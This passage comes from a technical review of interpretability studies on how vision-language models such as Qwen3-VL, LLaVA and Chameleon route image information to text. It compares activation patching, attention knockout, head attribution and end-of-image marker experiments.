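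Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026) used such swaps in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* to determine which route visual information takes for each kind of question. They worked mainly with Qwen3-VL-4B and repeated the central experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3.5-4B. They conclude that the direct-route and text-mediated accounts are both right, but for different tasks.

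### Two intact images and one question

The researchers tested three tasks, each on both drawings and photographs. In the recognition task, the model names an object. In the localisation task, it answers questions such as "Where is the dog in the image?" In the relations task, it answers questions such as "Where is the dog in relation to the cat?"

Each drawing shows a coloured shape at the top, bottom, left or right of a white background. The relation task adds another shape in the centre. Each task has 400 drawings, and the two drawings in a pair differ only in the property being tested. In the recognition task, for example, a circle might become a star of the same colour in the same place.

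Photographs are harder to match. For relations and localisation, the researchers mirrored each photo, which turns "left" into "right" but also moves everything else in the scene. For recognition, they took questions from Neo and colleagues, most often "What is the person holding?", and paired photos that share a question but show different objects and differ in many other ways.

Salazar and colleagues kept only pairs in which the model answered correctly for both images. They patched the image tokens, the question tokens and the last position separately. When activations from the black cow's run are patched into the brown cow's run, the recovery score now measures how far the patch raises the probability of "black" towards its value for the black cow.

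### Which activations the answer follows

In the simplest experiment, the researchers patched the question tokens in every layer at once. These tokens then hold what they would hold for the black cow and cannot receive any information from the brown one, while the image tokens still hold the brown cow. The answer shows which group of tokens determines the model's output. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that matched the question tokens; the rest matched the image tokens.

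| Task | Drawings (%) | Photographs (%) | Pairs of photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 0.0 | 3.3 | 61 |
| Relations | 98.0 | 91.4 | 959 |
| Localisation | 0.0 | 89.9 | 1,770 |

Information about relations passes through the question tokens, but information used for recognition does not. The recognition figure for photographs comes from only two of 61 pairs, although the 200 pairs of drawings give the same result. For localisation, the route depends on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that this is because the model has to find the dog among other objects in a photo before it can report where it is, whereas a drawing contains only a single shape on white.

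Patching one layer at a time shows at which layers information moves between tokens. In relation questions, swapping activations at the image tokens changes the answer only in the early layers. Swapping them at the question tokens changes the answer around the middle of the network, and swapping them at the last position does so in later layers. In recognition, swapping activations at the image tokens changes the answer through most of the network, while swapping them at the question tokens has no effect at any layer.

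Patching a single layer could miss information that later layers supply again, because the question tokens keep attending to the original image. But patching three neighbouring layers together gave the same pattern, as did rewording the questions and testing two larger models of the same family. In the 8B version, though, only 79.5% of the answers about relations in drawings followed the question tokens.

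InternVL3.5-4B behaved like Qwen, with somewhat lower recovery scores. The one difference in LLaVA-1.5-7B was that it used the question tokens for localisation in drawings as well as in photographs. The evidence on relations in LLaVA comes from the photographs, because its results on relations in drawings are unreliable. It answered only 28.5% of those questions correctly, compared with 24.8% without the image, so few pairs can have qualified for patching, and many of those could have been lucky guesses.

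The swaps come closer to testing for concepts than the ablations did, because the researchers can predict the new answer rather than only that the model will fail. In the drawings, the swaps also change only one property. But both runs contain the same question, so activations that change the answer from "left" to "right" may encode the position itself or only the word "right" as the upcoming answer.

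### Listing the possible answers

The wording of the prompt can change the route that visual information takes. In the experiments above, the prompt ended with "Answer with a single word". Salazar and colleagues also used prompts that list the allowed answers, such as "Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle". With these prompts, swapping activations at the question tokens in the middle layers often changed the answer in the recognition task, which it had never done with the single-word prompt. The route did not change in the relations and localisation tasks.

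The listed options, like "wood or metal" in the GQA questions, give the model positions where it can collect visual information. Without the list, no position before the answer corresponds to "star".

The researchers counted the options as question tokens, so adding the list also meant patching more tokens. The shift may come entirely from the added tokens, with the words "What is the shape of the object" contributing as little as before. Patching the options separately from the rest of the question would test this. In either case, the visual information reaches the last position through text tokens.

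### Question tokens in front of a noise image

To test whether an unused route still carries the information, Salazar and colleagues gave the model an image of random noise and copied in the question tokens' activations from a run with the intact image, again in every layer. The last position could then get nothing useful from the image tokens. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-4B still gave the right answer.

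| Task | Drawings (%) | Photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 100.0 | 81.9 |
| Relations | 100.0 | 94.9 |
| Localisation | 100.0 | 95.8 |

So the question tokens hold the object's identity, even though the answer did not depend on them in the swaps. Their activations come from an ordinary, undamaged run, so the model normally puts this information there. With a plain black image instead of noise, recognition in photographs rose to 91.7%.

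These percentages measure an easier task than answering freely, because a run counted as correct if the right answer scored highest among the valid ones, for example the four positions or 22 object names. In the localisation drawings, the right position ranked first among the four candidates every time, but the patched model's actual first choice was "center" in 399 of 400 cases, and the recovery score was only 0.08. The model also preferred "center" for 184 of the 400 intact drawings. The question tokens thus held enough information to rank the positions but not to restore the original probabilities.

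The researchers then used attention knockout on intact images, blocking each link in all layers. The table shows the change in Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy in percentage points.

| Images and task | Image hidden from last position | Image hidden from question | Question hidden from last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings, recognition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Drawings, relations | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Drawings, localisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
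| Photographs, recognition | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Photographs, relations | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Photographs, localisation | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

Hiding the image from the last position barely lowers Qwen's performance, even in recognition, where the swaps had suggested that information travels directly from the image to that position. A researcher with only the knockout results would conclude that Qwen does not use this direct route at all.

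If information about relations passes through the question tokens, hiding those tokens from the last position should lower the score a lot, but the last column shows a drop of only 1.5 points. This is probably because the researchers neither blocked nor patched the special tokens that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens sit between the question and the last position, so they can attend to the question tokens and pass information from them to the last position.

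The evidence for the direct route has the same gap. Special tokens can also attend to the image, so when the answer in a recognition swap follows the image, the information may have travelled from the image tokens to a special token and then to the last position. The swaps show only that the model does not take the object's identity from the words of the question. Swapping the special tokens on their own would show whether the last position gets this information directly from the image tokens.

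### A default route and a fallback

A toy model helps explain how these results fit together. In this model, the cow's colour is available at both the image tokens and the question token "animal". The last position reads it from "animal" only if the image tokens lack it, so the text-mediated route is a fallback.

| Experiment | Colour at image tokens | Colour at "animal" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
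| Intact model | brown | brown | brown |
| Image hidden from last position | none | brown | brown |
| "Animal" hidden from last position | brown | none | brown |
| Noise image, question activations from the intact run | none | brown | brown |
| Question activations from the black cow | brown | black | brown |
| Image tokens from the black cow, swapped after "animal" has its colour | black | brown | black |

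If the rule is reversed, so that the last position reads from "animal" first, only the answers in the two swaps change. The answers in the top four rows stay the same, so the knockouts and the noise image can't distinguish the two models. These tests show what each route can do, which matters for predicting how the model behaves when damaged, but they don't show which route it uses by default.

Text-only models show something similar, called self-repair, and backup heads are one form of it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each attention layer, they used the logit lens to measure how much its output added to the logit of the expected word. They then replaced that output with the same layer's output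 from another prompt and measured the later layers again.

In their examples, the attention in a later layer increased its contribution to the expected word. Late feed-forward networks, which normally lower the logit of the most likely word, also lowered it less when the attention layer no longer raised it. These two effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they made up for about 70% of the loss.

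McGrath and colleagues separate the two effects with a small formula. Let a component produce $x$, which equals the input $u$ in normal operation, and let later layers add a response $f$:

$$y = x + f(x, u)$$

In self-repair, $f$ is 0 while $x$ is intact and becomes $u$ when a researcher sets $x$ to 0, so the output is $u$ either way. In erasure, $f = -x$, so the later layers cancel the component and the output is always 0. Removing $x$ changes nothing in either case, even though the component supplied the answer under self-repair and never influenced it under erasure.

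Erasure also seems to be common in undamaged models. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to an activation in seven families of text models. In five of them, each layer's contribution tended to oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both contributions have the same length, the later layer cancels a fifth of the earlier one. Removing a layer's output can therefore do less harm than its size suggests, even if no second source exists. They did not test Vicuna, LLaVA's language model.

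Salazar and colleagues call the rerouting in Qwen a stronger form of self-repair because accuracy hardly falls, while text models recover only in part. That comparison is shaky because their study measured accuracy, whereas McGrath and colleagues measured a logit. A model that regains 70% of a lost logit will often still rank the right word first. To compare the two fairly, Salazar and colleagues would have to report how far the logits fell when they blocked the direct route.

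The mechanism may also differ. Later layers in the text model changed what they contributed, whereas some rerouting in a multimodal model follows from the attention formula alone. Hiding the image tokens raises the weights on the question tokens, which already hold the object's identity.

### When the two sources disagree

Interchange patching also creates an unnatural situation. No real photo would produce activations for a brown cow at the image tokens and a black cow at the question tokens. The tokens that determine the answer when the two conflict may not be the ones the model relies on when they agree, and it may rely on both.

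Suppose the image tokens add 3 to the logit of the colour they hold and the question tokens add 2. In the original run on an image of a brown cow, "brown" gets 5 and "black" gets 0. If the question-token activations are replaced with those from a matched image of a black cow, "brown" gets 3 and "black" gets 2, so the answer is still "brown". Counting only changed answers would therefore give the question tokens zero influence, although they normally supply two fifths of the logit for "brown".

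The recovery score is a partial remedy because it would register the change in this example. If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "black" rises from 0.007 to 0.27, which gives a score of about 0.27. But if the contributions were 30 and 20, "black" would stay below 0.0001 and the score would be almost zero, even though the question tokens would still contribute two fifths of the total. The difference between the two logits avoids this problem, because in both versions the swap moves it 40% of the way from its value for the brown cow to its value for the black one. Salazar and colleagues found no such effect of the question tokens in recognition.

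The strongest support for the swap results comes from an experiment that hides the image from the question tokens, which gives the model no second answer to choose from. In photographs, this lowered Qwen's score by 34.9 points for relations, 18.3 for localisation and 2.7 for recognition. The drops were largest in the tasks where the answer followed the question tokens in the swaps. The source that determined the answer in the swaps also varied by task, which rules out a general tendency for text to override images or the reverse.

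For relations, this is good evidence that Qwen reads visual information from the question tokens by default. For recognition, the swaps support the weaker claim that the image tokens dominate when the two carry conflicting information, so the question tokens might still contribute. A researcher could test this by replacing the question tokens' activations with those from a photo of an empty field, which removes the cow without introducing another colour for it, and measuring how far the logit of "brown" falls.

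All these results concern the word that gives the answer. Salazar and colleagues also gave the model the start of a longer reply, such as "The dog is located at the", and found the same routes for the word that followed. These tests do not cover captions or step-by-step reasoning, in which the model produces many words and may draw on the image again for each.

### Reconciling the knockout studies

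Neo and colleagues found a direct route using open questions about objects, while Zhang and colleagues found a text-mediated route using six types of question from GQA. The swaps suggest two possible reasons for the difference, the task and the answer options. Matching each GQA question type to the most similar task shows how much of the difference each reason explains.

| GQA type | Nearest task in the swaps | Options in the question | Route expected from the swaps |
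|---|---|---|---|
| ChooseAttr | Recognition, of a property | Yes | Text-mediated, because of the options |
| ChooseCat | Recognition | Yes | Text-mediated, because of the options |
| ChooseRel | Relations | Yes | Text-mediated |
| CompareAttr | Relations, if comparisons work alike | No | Text-mediated |
| LogicalObj | None | No, answer is yes or no | Unclear |
| QueryAttr | Localisation in photographs | No | Text-mediated |

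The options matter most for ChooseAttr and ChooseCat, which would resemble recognition without them. They are not needed to explain the other types. Zhang and colleagues selected only questions about position for QueryAttr, although it looks like an open question about any attribute. Swaps on photographs predict the text-mediated route for such questions. They are also consistent with the slight direct effect in the knockouts, since about 10% of Qwen's answers in this task followed the image.

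The options are therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though the task is the larger part. Nobody has tested this on the GQA questions. A simple test would be to ask "What was used to make the door?" with and without "wood or metal", hiding the image from the last position each time. If the options matter, the knockout should do more harm without them, unless a fallback makes up for the loss. Swapping the question tokens' activations between images of a wooden and a metal door would avoid the problem of fallbacks. Salazar and colleagues similarly settle a disagreement about spatial reasoning between Kang and colleagues and Cui and colleagues by separating questions about relations from questions about recognition.

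Fallback routes explain how the direct route can be the default even though knocking it out has little effect. They don't fully explain why up to a third of LLaVA's answers failed in Neo and colleagues' tests, while hiding the whole image from the last position in Qwen did no harm on questions from the same set. The models differ, and so does the scoring. Salazar and colleagues ranked 22 object names, so a model that began its answer with "computer" could still get credit if "laptop" ranked above the other 21, whereas Neo and colleagues judged the answer the model gave.

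LLaVA fits the reconciliation less well than Qwen does. The swaps showed no sign that its recognition goes through the question tokens. Yet when Salazar and colleagues hid the image from the question tokens, LLaVA's accuracy on the drawn shapes fell from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its score without any image. It could not use the direct route, even though that route was still open. The same knockout did not lower the accuracy of Qwen or InternVL.

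The way the pairs were built may explain this. A swap can only transfer information that differs between two images, and the shape's location and colour stay the same in the recognition drawings. LLaVA's question tokens may hold the shape's location, which the last token then uses to find the right image tokens. Swapping would have no effect, because the location is the same in both runs, but hiding the image would remove it. The last token would then depend on the question tokens for the shape's location and on the image tokens for what the shape is.

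The knockout may also simply have disrupted the model. Kaduri and colleagues found that InternVL2-76B produced an apology instead of a description of a photo when the prompt's tokens could not attend to the image. But a change in the kind of reply would not explain the result here. The score depends only on how the model ranks four shape names, so that ranking must have stopped depending on the image.

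Pairs in which both the shape and its location change could distinguish these explanations. If the question tokens hold the location, swapping them should direct the last token position to an empty part of the drawing, and the model should not reliably name either shape. For LLaVA, the swaps and the knockouts still support different conclusions on the task meant to show the direct route.

### How late a clean image token can still help

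Another check is to find the layer at which the answer stops depending on the image tokens. Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) did this for seven models in *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*. They degraded photos with blur, darkening or noise, aiming to lower accuracy by about 15 points, and kept the cases that the model answered correctly with the clean photo and incorrectly with the degraded one. They then replaced all image tokens at one layer with their clean values and counted how many answers became correct.

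The repair limit is their term for the layer where this number drops to half its starting value. The table shows it for MMBench, a benchmark of four-option questions. The third column gives the layer from which restoring the positions after the image, rather than the image tokens, brings back at least half the answers. Decimals come from interpolation between layers.

| Model | Layers | Text positions suffice from | Repair limit for image tokens |
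|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 8.7 | 10.0 |
| Idefics3-8B | 32 | 8.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 28 | 12.3 | 14.1 |
| Mistral 3.1-24B | 40 | 13.1 | 15.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 36 | 14.1 | 17.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 48 | 22.0 | 26.4 |

At layers between the two values in a row, either group alone is enough to give the right answer in at least half the cases. In LLaVA, this overlap spans little more than one layer.

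The third column also shows whether the image tokens are still necessary. If a researcher damages the image tokens at layer 9 of a clean run, the model has degraded image tokens and clean text positions. Restoring the text positions at layer 9 of a degraded run produces the same combination, so the remaining layers compute the same answer. Testing whether the image tokens are still necessary is therefore the same experiment as testing whether the text positions are already sufficient, provided the two groups together cover every position that differs between the runs.

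The repair limit may not be the point where the intact model stops taking information from the image, because patching into a degraded run could trigger a fallback. For LLaVA, a separate test suggests that the two coincide. Using clean photos, Bhutani and colleagues blocked all attention from the text positions to the image from a given layer onward. Half of the answers that depended on the image survived when the block began at layer 10.1.

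A repair limit of layer 10 may reflect the question format, because every question in the repair experiments lists its options. The swaps show that options can move recognition onto the text-mediated route, and a model that has already compared the options with the image by layer 10 does not need to use the image again. This could explain the apparent conflict with Neo and colleagues, who found the direct link most important in layers 15 to 24. The two results would be consistent if the limit came much later for open questions such as "What is on the bed?", which Bhutani and colleagues did not test. The limit alone also does not show which route the model uses, because their text positions include the special tokens and the last position.

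Restoring only a few image tokens can repair the model's answer. Bhutani and colleagues used the gradient to estimate how much changing each token from degraded to clean would raise the probability of the right answer, then ranked the tokens by this estimate. At the input of LLaVA's language model, restoring the top 11 or so of the 576 tokens repaired half as many answers as restoring all of them. Reaching the same level took about 127 tokens when they were restored in random order. This agrees with the ablation studies, in which a small group of tokens held most of the information about an object.

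The researchers also tried to predict the repair limit from clean photos alone. They replaced the image tokens at each layer with those of a plain grey image and found the layer at which half of the image-dependent answers survived. They then added the average gap between this layer and the repair limit in the other six models, measured as a share of model depth. The predictions were off by 1.53 layers on average, compared with 3.65 layers when assuming that all models reach the limit at the same relative depth.

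The method did worse than average for LLaVA. The grey image gave layer 9.3, very close to the repair limit of 9.5 that the researchers measured on the coarser set of layers used for this test. But the other models have larger gaps, so adding their average gap moved the prediction to 12.6. The result also depends on how the limit is defined. When Bhutani and colleagues set the threshold at a quarter instead of half, the prediction for GQA questions became slightly worse than simply assuming equal depth, with an error of 4.01 layers compared with 3.86.

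## Intervening on single attention heads and single tokens

Swapping or restoring a whole group of tokens shows when the answer stops depending on the image, but not how many tokens and attention heads carry information from the image to the text. Information about the cow could reach the text through hundreds of connections, or nearly all of it could pass through one token or a few heads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and each has its own weights that determine what it attends to and what it copies.

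### Patching one head at a time

In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024) patched single attention heads in BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B without using noise. They corrupted either the image or the text, but not both at once. To corrupt the image, they used a semantic image pair, replacing the original with a photo whose label differs in one element, such as a goat instead of a puppy lying on grass. To corrupt the text, they used symmetric token replacement, swapping both answer options for two wrong ones with the same number of tokens.

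The questions offered two options, such as "Is this person feeling happy or angry?", and came from three datasets. SVO-Probes has photos labelled with a subject, a verb and an object. MIT-States shows objects in different states, such as modern and ancient buildings, and the third dataset contains small grey portraits with facial expressions. The researchers used 500 questions per dataset, all of which BLIP had answered correctly. BLIP gave the exact answer only 16.1% of the time on SVO-Probes, so the traces cover a small and possibly unusual part of that dataset.

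Patching with the second photo revealed effects in BLIP's early and middle feed-forward layers. Adding noise on the same questions revealed effects only in the last layer, as Palit and colleagues had found. This fits the suspicion that the oversized noisy embeddings had masked the effects of the earlier layers.

The effect of a head is the change in the gap between the logits of the right and the wrong option:

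$$\text{effect} = (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})_{\text{patched}} - (z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}})_{\text{corrupted}}$$

This is a raw difference rather than a recovery score. In LLaVA, Golovanevsky and colleagues patched each head at "Assistant:", the label at the end of the prompt that introduces the model's reply. Some heads had an average effect of up to 0.4, which multiplies the odds of the right option over the wrong one by about 1.5. At the token of the correct option, such as "puppy", no head exceeded 0.016, which raises the odds by less than 2%. In BLIP, they patched the cross-attention heads at the correct option. They report effects of up to 20% for corrupted images and 6% for corrupted text, but don't explain what the percentages refer to.

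A head counts as universal if its effect is consistently more than two standard deviations above the average across all three datasets. BLIP has three such heads, one for corrupted images, one for corrupted text and one for both. LLaVA has twelve for images only, all in layers 14 to 20, and two for text only. The number of LLaVA heads that matter for both is unclear, because the paper gives it as seven in one place and six in another, and its table lists one head twice.

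The researchers take the heads that matter for both text and image corruption as a sign that images and words convey similar information to the model, but a simpler explanation is that these heads copy the chosen option to the end of the prompt. Symmetric token replacement removes the word "puppy" from the prompt, so a head that copies the chosen option will help to restore the answer. The same head will also help when the photo is wrong, because the model then chooses the wrong option and the head copies that instead. It would count as universal without combining image and text itself.

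### Reading a head's function from its attention map

Golovanevsky and colleagues assigned a function to each universal head in BLIP and to the LLaVA heads that matter for both kinds of corruption.

| Function | What the attention map shows | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection | Attention from a word falls on the matching object | BLIP, layer 3, head 0 |
| Object suppression | Attention avoids the object and falls on a few uninformative patches | BLIP, layer 5, head 3 |
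| Outlier suppression | Attention avoids those few patches and spreads evenly over the rest | BLIP, layer 0, head 11; the LLaVA heads |

The researchers identified the heads by patching but inferred their functions from where the heads attend. They acknowledge that attention offers a plausible explanation of a prediction but not necessarily a faithful one. The detection head's attention maps are at least specific, linking "puppy" to the puppy and, for the portraits, words such as "anger" to the mouth region.

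An attention map alone can't show that a head suppresses an object. A head that attends to the grass instead of the puppy is copying information from the grass. Whether it also weakens the puppy's influence on the answer depends on what later layers do with that information. To test this, a researcher could make the head attend to the puppy and see whether the model becomes more likely to answer "puppy". Similarly, forcing the detection head to attend to the goat in a photo with both animals should make "goat" more likely.

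The head in layer 5 also changes function with the dataset. It avoids objects in SVO-Probes and MIT-States, but on the portraits it avoids the uninformative patches. Golovanevsky and colleagues describe it as one head with several functions, but it might have a single function that the maps don't show.

They conclude from the same maps that cross-attention in BLIP links words to objects in the image, while self-attention in LLaVA does not. But the LLaVA maps they describe come from heads that matter for both kinds of corruption. The twelve heads that matter only when the image changes are more obvious candidates for making this link. The tiny effects at the option tokens are also weak evidence, since many heads could each contribute a little.

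### Ten thousand random ablations per image

In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that the transfer of information from image to text is spread over many heads. They asked ten models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, "What is the main object in the image? Please answer with a single word." For each model, they used 200 COCO photos with a single main object that the model had named correctly.

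The head ablation replaced the keys and values that a head receives from the image tokens with averages over 100 other images. The keys determine how much attention a token gets, and the values are what the head copies from it. The text tokens can therefore still attend to the image positions, but the head passes them no information specific to this image. This disturbs the model less than attention knockout, which removes the image positions from attention entirely.

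Ablating one head at a time had little effect. For 80% of the images, no single head in LLaVA-1.5-7B accounted for more than 5% of the answer's logit. Kim and colleagues therefore ablated a random 75% of all heads at once, recorded the logit, and repeated this 10,000 times for every image. They scaled the logit so that 1 is its value with all heads intact and 0 its value with all heads ablated, then fitted a linear model:

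$$\hat\pi(x) = b + \sum_n \theta_n x_n$$

Here $x_n$ is 1 if head $n$ is intact and 0 if it is ablated, and $\theta_n$ estimates how much the head contributes. They fitted the regression on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest. It explained 82% of the variation in the logit for LLaVA-1.5-7B and between 77% and 92% for the other models. The method, called head attribution, takes about 0.8 hours per image on one graphics processor.

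Coefficients estimated from the random runs can differ from the effects of ablating heads one by one. Suppose two heads carry the same information, and the logit is 1 if either is intact and 0 otherwise. Ablating one of them in the full model changes nothing, so each appears to contribute 0. In the random runs, each head determines the logit when the other is missing, which happens 75% of the time, so both get a coefficient of 0.75. If the logit is 1 only when both heads are intact, ablating either one in the full model reduces it to 0, so each appears to contribute 1. In the random runs, each head then affects the logit only when the other is present, which happens 25% of the time, so both get a coefficient of 0.25.

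Head attribution thus finds heads that can substitute for one another, but underestimates heads that work only in combination. Its coefficients describe a model with three quarters of its image connections removed, which may make fallback routes more active than usual. They are evidence that information passes through a head, but not that the intact model uses that route by default.

The researchers tested the ranking in two more ways. To test whether the most important heads are sufficient, they ablated all heads and then restored the top-ranked ones until the logit exceeded 0.8. To test whether those heads are necessary, they started from the intact model and ablated the top-ranked ones until the logit fell below 0.2. Head attribution reached both thresholds with fewer heads than rankings by attention weight or by the effect of single ablations. The paper plots the numbers of heads but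 doesn't state them. The second test required many more heads than the first, and the gap grew with model size. A small set of heads can thus transfer enough information to name the object, but other heads can do the same when that set is missing.

The important heads are mostly in the middle to late layers. In the paper's examples for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with pictures of a dog, a boat and a doughnut, ten of the top-ranked heads all lie in layers 14 to 20, the same range as NOTICE's twelve image heads. None of the ten is among those twelve, although both studies used the same model. This may be because the methods differed. Golovanevsky and colleagues replaced a head's entire output at "Assistant:", including information from other words, whereas Kim and colleagues removed only the information the head took from the image. One study also gave two answer options in its questions, while the other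 gave none. The layer range therefore matches across the studies, but the important heads may differ between tasks.

Attention weights did not predict which heads mattered. In the LLaVA models, some early heads attend strongly to the image but contribute little to the answer.

### A head pattern for each kind of object

Some heads contributed to almost every answer, and others only to answers about certain objects. Images of the same kind of object had similar patterns of coefficients, and related kinds tended to cluster together. The patterns stayed stable when the researchers reworded the question, with average similarities of 0.91 to 0.97, and when they used sketches and clip art as well as photos. Kim and colleagues conclude that which heads contribute depends on what the object means rather than how it looks.

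This comes closer to a concept than most localisation results, because a drawn dog and a photographed dog share few pixels. But they also share the answer "dog", and the coefficients measure each head's effect on the logit of that word, so the similarity could reflect the answer rather than the object. With the logit lens, one head's output for the dog picture gave "dog", "fetch" and "beach", and another's for the boat gave "boat", "floating" and "dock". A head that promotes words about boats will get a high coefficient whenever the answer is "boat". Asking for colours would help to separate the two explanations. The patterns would follow the answer if they were alike for a brown dog and a brown sofa, and the object if they were alike for a brown dog and a black dog.

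### Which tokens the important heads connect

Kim and colleagues also located the text tokens where these heads deliver image information. They kept only the smallest set of heads that preserved 80% of the logit, then blocked image information from one text token at a time. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, only parts of the label "ASSISTANT:" had a substantial effect, and its colon, the last position of the prompt, had the largest. Letting only three of the label's five tokens receive image information preserved 97.7% of the remaining logit. Across the ten models, the tokens identified this way preserved between 82% and 99%.

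None of the words in "What is the main object in the image?" mattered. This agrees with the swaps by Salazar and colleagues, in which recognition did not depend on the question tokens unless the prompt listed the options. Those swaps did not test the special tokens between the question and the last position, and in LLaVA some image information passes through such tokens. The direct route for recognition therefore runs partly through the label, which may also explain why many answers survived when Neo and colleagues hid the object from the last position alone.

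Salazar and colleagues found that LLaVA could no longer name drawn shapes when they hid the image from the question tokens. Yet it can name the main object of a photo when those tokens receive only average image information. Hiding the image may have disrupted the model, which is less likely to happen with averages. But a photo's main object may also be easier to find than a small shape on a white background, so the same drawings would have to be tested with averages to tell these explanations apart.

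Kim and colleagues go further and claim that no significant image information reaches the question tokens. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that the answer doesn't depend on image information in those tokens. They had already removed most heads, possibly including some that bring visual information to the question, and in Qwen the question tokens contained an object's identity even though the answer did not normally depend on the information there.

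To find which image tokens the information came from, they repeated the regression with tokens in place of heads. In LLaVA, a sparse subset of the tokens on the main object contributed most, along with a few in the background. This supports the ablation results for object tokens but also shows that many of those tokens aren't needed. Attention weights predicted the contributions of tokens fairly well, unlike those of heads, and had a correlation of 0.70 with the token coefficients in LLaVA-1.5-7B. However, many tokens with high attention weights contributed nothing.

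### One token behind the image

In some other models, a single token does carry most of the image information. In *The Narrow Gate*, Serra, Ortu and colleagues (2024) compared Chameleon and Emu3, which were trained from scratch on images and text together and can generate both, with four models built on existing language models: LLaVA-OneVision, Pixtral, Janus and VILA-U. In all six, a special token marks the end of the image. This token is the same for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image must have come from the image tokens through attention.

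The researchers used attention knockout to hide either the end marker or all the image tokens from the text that follows. When they hid the image tokens, the text could still attend to the marker, and the marker could still attend to the image. The table shows the scores on VQAv2, a set of questions about photos, and on COCO captions.

| Model | Questions: intact | Marker hidden | Image hidden | Captions: intact | Marker hidden | Image hidden |
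|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| Emu3 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| Janus-1.3B | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| VILA-U | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

Hiding the single marker token hurts Chameleon's performance more than hiding the entire image. Serra and colleagues say the same of Emu3, but this is true only for its captions. On the questions, Emu3's performance drops more when the image tokens are hidden, so it has a second path that matters for specific details. Hiding the marker has almost no effect on the other four models.

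The scores of exactly 0 for LLaVA-OneVision and Janus suggest that the knockout stopped these models from giving ordinary answers, as well as blocking information from the image. Many VQAv2 questions can be guessed without the image, and Pixtral and VILA-U still score almost 0.4 without access to it. The comparison with the marker still holds because hiding the marker did not reduce performance.

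Attention weights alone would have been misleading for Chameleon. In its middle and final layers, the last image token receives 66% to 86% of the text's attention to the image and the end marker. But hiding that token lowers the question score only to 0.42, and its activation contains almost no information about what the image shows. Serra and colleagues measured this information using images of 100 kinds of animal, checking how many of the 30 most similar activations came from images of the same class. For the end marker in Chameleon-7B, more than 40% did, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For the last image token, the share was close to zero.

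They then copied the marker's activation at a single layer from a run on one intact image into a run on another. They used the prompt "This animal is a" and ten pairs of animals, such as flamingo and great grey owl, with 100 images of each animal. The patch made the animal in the source image more likely than the one in the target image in about 90% of cases for Chameleon and 75% for Emu3, but only at layers beyond roughly the first third of the network. In LLaVA-OneVision, the animal in the target image always remained more likely.

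The knockout shows that Chameleon needs the marker for captions, and patching shows that the marker can determine the answer even while the image tokens still encode another animal. Together they are good evidence that Chameleon reads the animal from the marker by default. Emu3 probably does the same, though less completely.

Serra and colleagues suggest three reasons why Chameleon and Emu3 differ from LLaVA. Both models learned to generate images as well as text, neither was built on a finished language model, and their image encoders represent local detail rather than meaning. CLIP and similar encoders produce vectors that already encode much of the image's content, and the image and text activations in LLaVA-OneVision grow more alike in later layers. In Chameleon they stay nearly at right angles, which might favour a single token that translates between them. The comparison cannot fully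 separate the three reasons, because all of them apply to both models. It does show that generating images is not enough to make a model rely on the marker, since Janus and VILA-U also generate images but do not rely on it.

Chameleon's architecture does not require the model to use the marker either. Serra and colleagues trained Chameleon and Emu3 further on 15,000 examples while hiding the marker from the text. Afterwards, the models performed almost as well without the marker as with it. When the marker was left visible during the same training, the models still depended on it.

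### Do the last image tokens summarise the picture?

Basu and colleagues had proposed a narrow path for LLaVA too. On their factual questions, such as the one about the city where "this building" stands, they calculated how much each image token adds to the last word of that phrase. This attention contribution is a vector:

$$c_{ij} = \sum_h A_{ij}^h \, x_j W_V^h W_O^h$$

$A_{ij}^h$ is the weight with which position $i$ attends to position $j$ in head $h$, $x_j$ is the activation at position $j$, and the two matrices determine what the head copies from that position. The contributions were largest in the first attention layer and came mainly from image tokens 540 to 576. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens may summarise the image information relevant to the question, but leave testing this to future work.

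LLaVA's image tokens cannot depend on the question, but they could still hold a general summary. The first attention layer receives the vectors from the projector before the image tokens have exchanged any information inside the language model, so a summary present at that point would have to come from CLIP. CLIP's patches can exchange information in both directions, so there is no obvious reason for the summary to be concentrated in tokens from the bottom of the picture.

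A contribution can also be large without carrying information about the photo. If the late tokens added nearly the same long vector for every image, they would dominate this measurement but would not help the model tell the Space Needle from the Taj Mahal. Their position alone might explain such a pattern, because they are the image tokens closest to the text. Subtracting the average contribution over many photos would show how much is specific to the image.

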